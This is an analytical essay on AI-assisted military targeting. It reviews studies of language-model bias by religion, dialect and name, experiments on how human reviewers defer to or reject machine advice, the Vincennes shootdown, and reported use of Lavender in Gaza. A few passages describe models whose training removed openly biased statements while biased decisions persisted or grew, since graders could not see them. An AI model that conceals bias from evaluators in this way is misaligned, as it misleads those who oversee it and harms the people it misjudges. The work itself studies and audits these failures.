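Guey and colleagues tested models on judging how urgently armed police should respond to a call, a task closer to recommending a strike than writing a violent story is. They wrote transcripts of emergency calls in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the suspect wore a turban or had a Muslim name. Eleven recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then assigned each call one of five priority levels. With 15 pairs of transcripts, two languages and 30 repetitions, the test produced 19,800 answers.

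When a call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the added detail made almost no difference, with an average shift of 0.015 of a level. In ambiguous calls about loitering, an abandoned bag or a past theft, the average shift was 0.207, about 14 times as large. Signs of being Muslim had the largest average effect (0.193), followed by gender (0.117) and a description of the suspect as a Black man (0.082).

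The effect did not always match the stereotype. When a caller reported a man leaving a backpack in a subway station and hurrying away, nine of the 11 models gave the English call a higher priority if he appeared to be Muslim. The average increase was 0.385 priority levels. But when the man was standing near a monument with a backpack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the Muslim version a priority 1.7 levels lower in English and two levels lower in Mandarin. Safety training may have overcorrected that model, but Guey and colleagues did not test this.

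The bias remained even though the prompt instructed every model to judge only the incident itself. The statistics look stronger than they are because many of the answers were near-duplicates. The researchers had switched off random sampling, and the 30 repetitions used only ten different openings and closings.

The concentration of bias in ambiguous cases is a bad sign for targeting, because those are the cases where analysts need help. A man firing a rocket launcher is easy to classify as a fighter, but a man who stands near a checkpoint every evening is not. The weaker the other evidence is, the more a name or a headscarf can influence the judgement. Applying these findings from emergency calls to targeting is an inference, because the tests did not include military intelligence.

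Evidence of bias by nationality is weaker. Drinkall found regional differences in simulated wars, but they were rarely significant. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between applicants for immigration and found that most nationalities had no significant effect on the choice. In interviews, though, the models suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks.

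### Dialect, Arabic and Persian

Dialect can reveal a person's background even when a file omits it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes giving language models the same statement in African American English, beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and in standard American English, beginning "I am so happy when I wake up", then asking about the speaker. The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "aggressive".

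The researchers also gave models tweets by an imaginary murderer and had them choose between a death sentence and life in prison. According to Science News Explores' *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*, the models chose death about 23% of the time when the tweets were in standard English and significantly more often when they were in African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard language couldn't explain the results. This makes it harder to predict how models will respond to other dialects.

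More recent models still react to dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts and collected more than four million answers. The table shows how many more "yes" answers per 100 the models gave, on average, when a text was in African American English instead of standard English, or contained an Arab name instead of a typically white American one.

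| Question | Change in "yes" answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Dialect: is the tone professional? | −77 |
| Dialect: does the writer express anger? | +15 |
| Dialect: is the text toxic? | +9 |
| Arab name: is the person warm? | −2 |
| Arab name: is the person emotional? | +2 |
| Arab name: would you hire the person? | +8 |

The effects of names were mostly small. Only 37 of the 741 comparisons between Arab and white names were statistically significant, and the models favoured Arab names on hiring. The effects of dialect were much larger. Some of the answers about professional tone are defensible, since many employers expect standard English, but the anger result is harder to excuse because the two versions had the same content. An analyst who asks a model which of 500 intercepted messages sound hostile could get a list with too many speakers of one dialect.

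Asking a model to compare people directly may make this worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression, using 2,019 pairs that expressed the same intent in the two dialects. The gap in ratings between the dialects grew when the models saw both versions together, though other versions of one of the models did not consistently show this increase. The finding matters for targeting because software that ranks candidates has to compare them.

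All of this evidence concerns American dialects and names, and Törnberg warns that it does not show that the same effects occur elsewhere. In the emergency-call test, gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while racial bias was about half as large. An audit in English could miss much of a model's bias in Arabic or Persian.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) presents a test of anti-Muslim bias that covers standard Arabic and three of its dialects. Results from it would be useful evidence for Gaza or Iraq, but Mohammad and Sheikh state that the numbers in their draft are placeholders, so there are no findings about Arabic yet. None of these tests covers Persian, the main language of Iran. It is reasonable to expect that models misread regional speech in both languages more often than standard speech, because they are trained on less of it, but we can only guess how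 much more often.

### Biased decisions without biased statements

Developers train models not to make prejudiced statements, and this has worked fairly well for direct questions. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the traits most strongly associated with them in the answers were all positive. But the traits most strongly associated with speakers of African American English were all negative. Training on human feedback had widened this gap in both models.

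The likely reason is that a biased decision, unlike a biased statement, usually isn't visible. If a model writes that Muslims are dangerous, a human grader can mark the answer down, and the model learns to avoid such sentences. But if it scores a file 7 out of 10, the grader can't tell that the same file with a different name would have scored 6. Someone would have to compare many pairs of files to see the bias. Törnberg suggests that this explains the hiring result, because auditors often test whether models reject job applicants with minority names, and developers have apparently corrected that bias until it reversed.

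Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose another mechanism in *Aligned but Blind*. They find that models trained in this way often fail to represent race internally. When a model does not represent "black" as referring to a person's race, nothing triggers what it learned about avoiding racial bias, but the word's negative associations can still affect its answer.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compared four generations of OpenAI models on 12 decision-making tests. Newer models gave openly biased answers less often, but the average gap between groups in their decisions rose from 0.069 for GPT-3 to 0.549 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 means the model always treats the groups differently. GPT-3's low figure may partly reflect weakness, since a model that answers almost at random treats every group alike. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) also found that bias in indirect tests tends to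 grow as models get larger, and that safety training does little to reduce it.

These results mostly come from models that answered immediately. Newer models often write out their reasoning first, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested whether this reduces bias. The study used a word-association test. For example, a model might have to assign either "Ben" or "Julia" to each word in a list about careers and families. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency. The averages below cover 15 stereotypes, including ones about Islam and Judaism.

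| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the bias by more than two-thirds in the GPT and Claude families and hardly changed it in the other two. The GPT comparison is between two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. These reductions are the best evidence that the problem isn't permanent. But reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, and it reduced well-known stereotypes, such as the link between race and guilt, more than others. A model may therefore give less weight to a man's religion and still treat his prepaid phone card as suspicious.

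A word-association test also doesn't measure decisions directly. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that scores on this kind of test predict the decisions models make, but a score of 0.18 is not a sound basis for estimating how many civilians would be wrongly marked.

### Are analysts easier to correct?

Defenders of targeting software can reply that the bias began with people. Analysts decided whom to watch and wrote the labels, and they would have the same prejudices without the software. Software can at least be tested fairly. Guey and colleagues gave each model 1,800 transcripts and changed one detail at a time. This test is harder to run on analysts, who would soon notice that they had received the same file twice with a different name.

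People also struggle with ambiguous cases. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which human dispatchers correctly classified 93% of calls about incidents in progress, but only 83% of other calls. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether people or models treat groups more unequally. Testing that would require giving people and models the same pairs of files.

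A buyer can also choose a less biased model. Average bias in the emergency-call test ranged from 0.033 of a level for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2, an eightfold difference. A low figure does not guarantee good judgement, since a model that gave every call the same priority would score zero. Retraining has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score, which reduced the bias for some traits. But the improvement often disappeared when the model was given the two versions side by side.

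This is a strong argument for testing software, but it doesn't show that armed forces test theirs. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that evidence of bias was easy to find for civilian AI and much scarcer for military AI. A later UNIDIR factsheet (2024) called for audits of military systems, datasets that record sex, and a gender review as part of the legal review of new weapons.

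SIPRI recommends representative data, tests for bias before purchase, and several layers of checking by users. But it also reports that some technical experts think nobody can adequately audit a military system based on machine learning, because its workings are too opaque and companies keep their training data secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states take that position.

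Even an opaque model can be tested for bias by anyone permitted to submit pairs of files that are identical except for one detail, such as the name, and read the answers. The larger problem is that such a test can detect only unequal treatment of otherwise identical files. A system that flags migrant workers because of their phone cards would pass a test that changes only the name on the file.

To detect that, an auditor would need the false-positive rate for each group, measured against independent evidence of who is a fighter. The public figures on real systems don't include these rates. The NSA's slides give a single false-positive rate for all of Pakistan's phones, and the published figures for Maven are broken down by weather and terrain, not by population. Even after a complete audit, someone would have to choose which rates to equalise, since they can't all be equal when base rates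 differ between groups.

Such an audit would also need data on about 2,300 confirmed civilians from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system wrongly marking 2% of one group's civilians and 1% of another's. Confirming that they are civilians means finding out whom they call, where they go and what they do for a living. Bruun and Bo warn that better data about a population can require more surveillance of it, and the communities with the least data would face the largest increase.

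## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Targeting software will keep making some mistakes, so armed forces rely on people to catch them. Reviewers' performance has two measures, the share of the software's false identifications they reject and the share of its correct identifications they reject.

### What a second filter removes

In the invented city, the software listed 900 combatants and 990 civilians. Suppose a reviewer has independent information, such as recent video or an informant's report, and rejects 80% of the civilians and 10% of the combatants. The approved list contains 810 combatants and 198 civilians, so about 20% of the approved names are civilians. If the reviewer sees only the record the software used, and rejects 20% of the civilians and again 10% of the combatants, about 49% of the approved names are civilians. The table also includes a reviewer who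 rejects half the names by tossing a coin. All these rejection rates are invented.

| Reviewer | Combatants approved | Civilians approved | Share of approvals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| Has independent information | 810 | 198 | 20% |
| Sees only the software's record | 810 | 792 | 49% |
| Tosses a coin | 450 | 495 | 52% |

A high rejection rate proves little by itself. The coin-tosser rejects half the list, but the approved half contains the same share of errors as the original. The reviewer who sees only the software's record rejects 288 names, or 15% of the list. An army could present that as careful checking, although the approved list is almost as inaccurate as the original.

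Reviewers who see only the software's record do badly because of correlated errors: they and the software tend to make mistakes on the same cases, often because both use the same information. The software marked Christo partly because he had made six calls to soldiers, and a reviewer who opens the call log will find the same six calls. An out-of-date entry in a shared database can likewise get past every check, as seems to have happened at Minab.

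Additional reviewers help only if they have different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently. If a second reviewer with separate evidence also rejects 80% of the remaining civilians and 10% of the combatants, about 40 civilians remain among 769 names, or 5%. All 198 civilians remain if the second reviewer has the same evidence as the first and reads it the same way. A commander and a lawyer who both sign off after reading the analyst's summary may add very little checking.

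A person can sometimes judge independently of the software even when both use the same data. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a program flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human looks at the video, sees no weapon and stops the mistake. People and image-recognition programs misread pictures for different reasons, so they won't necessarily make the same errors. But while a reviewer can check a video for a rifle, membership of an armed group isn't visible.

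Reviewers may also become less independent over time. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its characteristic error after the help stopped, and carried the bias over to ambiguous images. An analyst who has spent months approving the software's labels might repeat its mistakes even when working alone from raw video.

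Human review, the second filter, can also treat groups unequally. Suppose half of the 990 civilians on the list come from a community whose dialect the reviewer doesn't understand, and the reviewer rejects only 20% of them but 80% of the other civilians. The approved list then includes 396 civilians from that community and 99 others, although the software treated both groups alike. None of the experiments below tested whether reviewers protect some groups better than others.

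A catch rate of 80% may be too high, because people also misidentify targets without software. Law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Crootof argues that putting a human in the loop is not a solution by itself.

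### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Most experiments on it have used small American samples, and few have used military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

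After five practice images, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one. In most rounds an adviser then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

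Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The adviser must have agreed with them in about half of all the rounds with advice, so if few people changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants changed their answer in roughly 45% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what participants already knew about AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people near the average, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Few participants scored near the top of the scale, so the 16% is the least certain of the three figures.

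Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. For judging review, how often the changes were improvements is more useful than how often people changed their answers. Among people who had done badly during practice and then changed an answer, about 50% of the changes were improvements for those with the least AI background, and nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have made people follow the advice less often and helped them choose when to follow it.

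The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice images right, hardly better than guessing, and so had little reason to stick with their first answers. Participants who got every practice image wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. An experienced image analyst would probably behave more like the second group.

### The West Point cadets

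*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that the junior staff who identify aircraft differ from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a fair stand-in for these staff because there was no reason to expect the two to differ. In the later study, the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

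The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed a right answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because the total includes rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

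Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, while the public changed about 11.5% either way. (The paper's tables give higher overall rates than its text, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public instead of 6.5% and 11.6%, but cadets changed fewer answers in both.) The advice was random under both descriptions, so the descriptions carried no information about its quality, although trusting a tested system more is sensible in general. In a real unit, a reviewer who relies on such a description depends on whoever wrote it to be accurate.

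Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education caused the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice images right compared with 52% for the public. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for this, and for sex, age and attitudes to AI. But the model can't adjust for when each group took the test. The public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in May 2025. The cadets were also all from one country's academy, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

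The result is still good evidence that soldiers will not simply approve whatever a computer recommends. But the future officers followed some wrong advice even with time to check it, a guide to check it against and no enemy fire.

### Random advice on whether to kill

People defer to a machine's recommendation far more often when they can't check the answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 students and one with 423 American adults online. Each participant played the operator of an armed drone at 12 locations. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

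At each location, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked it as containing enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer, disagreeing half the time whether or not they were right. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

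| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had warned all participants that it could be wrong. Most of their first answers were right, so when participants gave way to its random objections, they introduced more errors than they corrected. The online group's final answers were less accurate than a coin toss.

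People changed 67.9% of their answers when the adviser was a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and 65.1% when it was a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. The robot's human likeness was therefore not the main reason people changed their answers. They did so more often if they thought the robot was intelligent, and on average the online group rated it as better at the task than themselves.

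If the machine had been as accurate as the participants assumed, changing their answers would have been reasonable. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time, a machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that the machine is right and the person is wrong is 0.80 × 0.35, or 0.28, and the probability of the reverse is 0.20 × 0.65, or 0.13. The machine is therefore right in 68% of disagreements. The participants' mistake was to assume the machine was accurate without evidence, and they received no feedback that could have corrected them. Reviewers in a war may not get much feedback either. Holbrook and colleagues point out that it is hard to learn from results when officials assume that people killed in strikes were combatants unless proven otherwise.

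More encouragingly, participants were less willing to abandon a first judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Reviewers might therefore be more resistant to a machine's advice to attack than to its advice to hold fire, and targeting systems mostly recommend attacks.

### When the software is nearly always right

In all these experiments, about half of the advice was wrong or contrary to the participant's judgement. A military would be unlikely to buy such an unreliable system, and one that is nearly always right is harder to review.

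According to a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, people consistently made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checking highly accurate automation takes time and reviewers seldom find an error. An analyst who spends three minutes on each file and catches every error finds one every half hour if one file in ten is wrong, but only one every five hours if one in 100 is wrong.

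*The Development of Overtrust* (2021) presents the same choice in an everyday setting. Participants imagined being on holiday while a robot fed their cat. They could phone home to check, but would then miss a jungle trip. The researchers made the robot fail after a run of successful feedings, when calling must have seemed least worthwhile.

Rare errors are also harder to recognise, for the same reason that rare targets are. Suppose a reviewer notices a child's bicycle outside a supposed barracks, and such a detail is three times as likely in a false file as in a correct one. The bicycle raises the chance that the file is false to 75% if half of all files are false, but to only 3% if one file in 100 is. A reviewer who has learned that the software is usually right will explain the bicycle away, and in the second case the file will be correct 97% of the time. But a 3% chance of error should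 be enough to make someone look again when a mistake means bombing a home.

A less watchful reviewer can cancel out an improvement in the software. In a hypothetical example, a list of 1,000 sites contains 100 false ones, and the reviewer catches 60, leaving 40. A new version of the software halves the false sites to 50, but the reviewer now trusts it more and catches only 10, so 40 still remain. A larger improvement would still reduce the total, but any estimate of a better model's benefit has to account for changes in the reviewer's catch rate.

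### Seconds, workload and fluent answers

Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds come closest to measuring time pressure. Participants changed their answers more often in these rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI and 4.1 when it came from a person. The effect is small, and because the aircraft were also better hidden in these rounds, it is unclear how much of it came from the shorter time limit. A comparison of seven seconds with ten is also weak evidence about the difference between a minute and a day.

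Workload probably matters more by limiting what a reviewer can look at. At three minutes each, one analyst would need about 95 hours to get through the city's 1,890 names. If the list has to be finished in a 12-hour shift, each name gets 23 seconds. That is enough to read the software's summary but not to request new video or ring someone who knows the district. A reviewer with access to independent information then has no time to use it and turns into one who sees only the software's record. In the invented example, the share of false approvals would rise from 20% to 49% without anyone becoming careless. (Early reports from Gaza described reviews lasting only seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think these were probably incorrect.)

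Pressure also tends to grow during a war. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official said that after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared target list and commanders start demanding new targets. Reviewers then get weaker candidate targets and less time to review each one.

Language models can also make review harder by presenting a weak case in confident prose. Defense One describes a study from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers and even relied on answers they knew were wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's default style made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Both studies concern general chatbot use, so they only suggest what to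 look for in targeting.

In a third paper, researchers including some at the Air Force Research Laboratory warn that language models make texts sound alike. Morteza Dehghani, a co-author, told Defense One that this "washes away signals about who the author is". Suppose the warehouse file contains a careful report from an experienced officer and a rumour from a paid informant. Their style might help an analyst tell them apart, but a language model's summary puts both in the same style.

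Adding explanations to the software's recommendations does not reliably prevent reviewers' errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation can help a reviewer spot a bad inference, such as treating six phone calls as proof of membership. But because it comes from the same data as the recommendation, it can't reveal that the phone belongs to someone else.

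### People who reject good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. In the easier rounds with AI advice, Kahn and colleagues report it 44.4% of the time among cadets and 45.1% among the public. They conclude that it is far more common than automation bias.

These figures probably don't measure aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in 44% of rounds, there should be about 520 rounds with AI advice. The reported percentages are out of 516, so they appear to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the cadet. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the 229 cases labelled as aversion make up 89% of the rounds with correct advice. Most of these cadets had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their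 measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence, though the effect is modest. The people who knew least about AI followed its advice somewhat less than people with average knowledge. People were readier to follow a human than an AI when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but readier to follow the AI when the adviser was described as still in training.

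Distrust is stronger on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants received advice from either a robot or a person. Many doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody reported following the robot blindly, but these are self-reports, and few people would admit to obeying a machine without thinking. Still, it is plausible that the same officer would accept a computer's identification of a building as a depot and reject its assessment of whether bombing the depot is worth ten civilian lives.

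Whether aversion harms civilians depends on what the software advises. If it marks a civilian as a fighter, a distrustful reviewer may save that person's life, though such distrust also lets real fighters escape. If it warns that a building is a school, a reviewer who distrusts the warning may approve a strike that kills civilians. Experts disagree about which of the two biases contributed to one of the best-known disasters involving a computerised weapon system.

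### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar with computers and displays. Crootof cites the incident as an example of automation bias, writing that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon and the crew believed it despite contrary data. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of the opposite, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the reading under stress.

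The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not fully support either account. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one on the radar, so they could not see the size difference that Crootof mentions.

The airliner's fighter label came from the crew. When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, an operator selected it on his screen and checked for transponder signals, which aircraft send to identify themselves. His equipment kept checking for signals near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It apparently picked up a real signal from a military aircraft on the ground, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator reported an F-14, and another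 crew member typed that label onto the large display.

The crew then made a second mistake. Aegis showed the airliner climbing steadily, reaching almost 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired. One crew member repeatedly announced that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed this on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown the error. The investigators concluded that if the captain had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired.

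As Crootof writes, a false label on a computer display helped to mislead the crew, but a person had put it there. People also overrode accurate data from the machine, as Kahn and colleagues write, but those data were an altitude and a transponder code, which did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 may be a clearer case of trusting automation too much. Horowitz and Kahn write that an error in an automated aid started a chain of failures, that the units usually deferred to the automatic settings, and that three people died.

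The *Vincennes* case is better evidence about correlated errors. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but according to the investigation, it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. Many people in the control room believed the aircraft was an F-14, and most of them had heard this from the same operator. The captain relied on the spoken reports of his air-defence adviser, who relied on one or two petty officers. One officer stood up and said "possible" commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. Two men on a nearby frigate with its own radar judged that the aircraft was an airliner, but there is no sign that their view reached the captain of the *Vincennes*.

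Stress and time pressure made matters worse. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and sharp turns were throwing books and equipment to the floor. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Navy medical experts suggested that the man who reported the descent had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

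Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because the aircraft was approaching and had not answered any warnings. Both found the captain's decision reasonable. The US military was investigating itself, so its conclusions about blame deserve some caution, but the ship's recorded data are strong evidence of what the machine displayed.

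### From a survey to a war

The percentages from these experiments are not reliable estimates of how often real reviewers catch errors. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble how armed forces detect threats. Participants had to remember a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second, whereas an analyst could usually look at the picture again. Analysts also know their subject and may have learned which of the software's labels to distrust.

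Other differences suggest that reviewers could do worse in war than in the laboratory. Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that thinking first may reduce overtrust, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which broadly similar interventions reduced it. A targeting reviewer usually sees the machine's recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion. The participants also worked alone, so the experiments couldn't reproduce errors that spread from one person to another, as the most damaging ones did on the *Vincennes*.

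How fear and exhaustion affect people's trust in machines is largely a guess. Holbrook and colleagues think stress may make people trust machines more, but their task was not very stressful. The *Vincennes* crew were under extreme stress and trusted one another more than they trusted the display.

An army could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding files with known errors to their ordinary work and counting how many of these the reviewers reject. About 100 such files would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. To keep errors as rare as they would be with good software, say one file in 100, the reviewers would have to go through 10,000 files.

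## The record from Gaza, Syria, Iraq and Somalia

If any army has tested its reviewers this way, it hasn't published the results. Outsiders know about AI targeting before the Iran war only from unnamed officers, official denials, a few admissions and counts of the dead.

### How Lavender and the Gospel reportedly worked

Two programs that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza have become the standard examples of AI targeting. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects to attack, while Lavender deals with people.

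Most of the detail about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said Lavender learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same traits in nearly everyone else in Gaza. Three people familiar with the systems later gave The Washington Post much the same account. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address and phone number, or were named in Hamas files.

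Changing address and phone number must have become a much weaker sign of militancy once the war began, because almost the whole population had to leave home. One officer also told +972 that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. Unless the developers corrected for this, ordinary refugees would have started to look more like militants.

The IDF, in its reply to The Guardian, described Lavender differently, as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained the footage and slides, he described software that rated Palestinians by how closely they resembled known militants. "We rank the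 results and determine the threshold," he said. The system was first used in May 2021 and may have been Lavender or something similar. The lecture is better evidence than the anonymous interviews because the speaker was in charge of such work and was presenting it as a success.

The two sides disagree less about the Gospel. In a public statement, the IDF (2024) says the system combines data from separate sources and points an analyst to objects that may have a military use. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, suggests in Opinio Juris that the software might propose an address, often a militant's family home, when several reports about him mention it. The Washington Post's sources also described image recognition that found tiny changes in years of satellite pictures, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher, and cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

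The language software did worse. Hamas members often said "batikh" (watermelon) when they meant a bomb, and an internal audit found that the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit.

### Where the 10% comes from

+972's sources said the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind each name.

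Lavender's 10% error rate is the share of people on its list who were wrongly marked, so its precision is 90%. On a list of 37,000, that is about 3,700 people. If the rate was estimated from a sample of 300, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

The true number could well be higher. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The number of names peaked at 37,000, presumably when the threshold was lowest, so the 90% figure may not apply to the names added then.

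It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, and the sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as a correct identification.

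Officers could also have the right name and still find the wrong person, because they located people through their phones. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Checking whether the named person belonged to Hamas would not reveal that someone else had his phone.

No outsider has seen the sample, and the IDF has not published an accuracy figure. The 10% figure indicates what some officers believed when they used the list, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people were killed because Lavender misidentified them.

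### Twenty seconds

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The armed wings have no female members, so a woman's voice meant the software had probably made a mistake.

This check can catch an error only if the person wrongly marked is a woman. If a Hamas member's phone had passed to his brother, the officer would hear a man and approve the strike. B. said he contributed nothing beyond "a stamp of approval".

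Some claims about Lavender have more support than others. In *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets*, the Guardian's article on the same interviews, McKernan and Davies (2024) give the number of officers behind several of the claims.

| Claim | Evidence | IDF's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in targeting | All six officers | It only helps analysts to cross-reference intelligence |
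| It marked up to 37,000 men | Four officers | It is not a list of people eligible for attack |
| For junior targets, officers checked only the person's sex | Several officers, one of whom gave the figure of 20 seconds | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Two officers | Commanders assess expected harm strike by strike |

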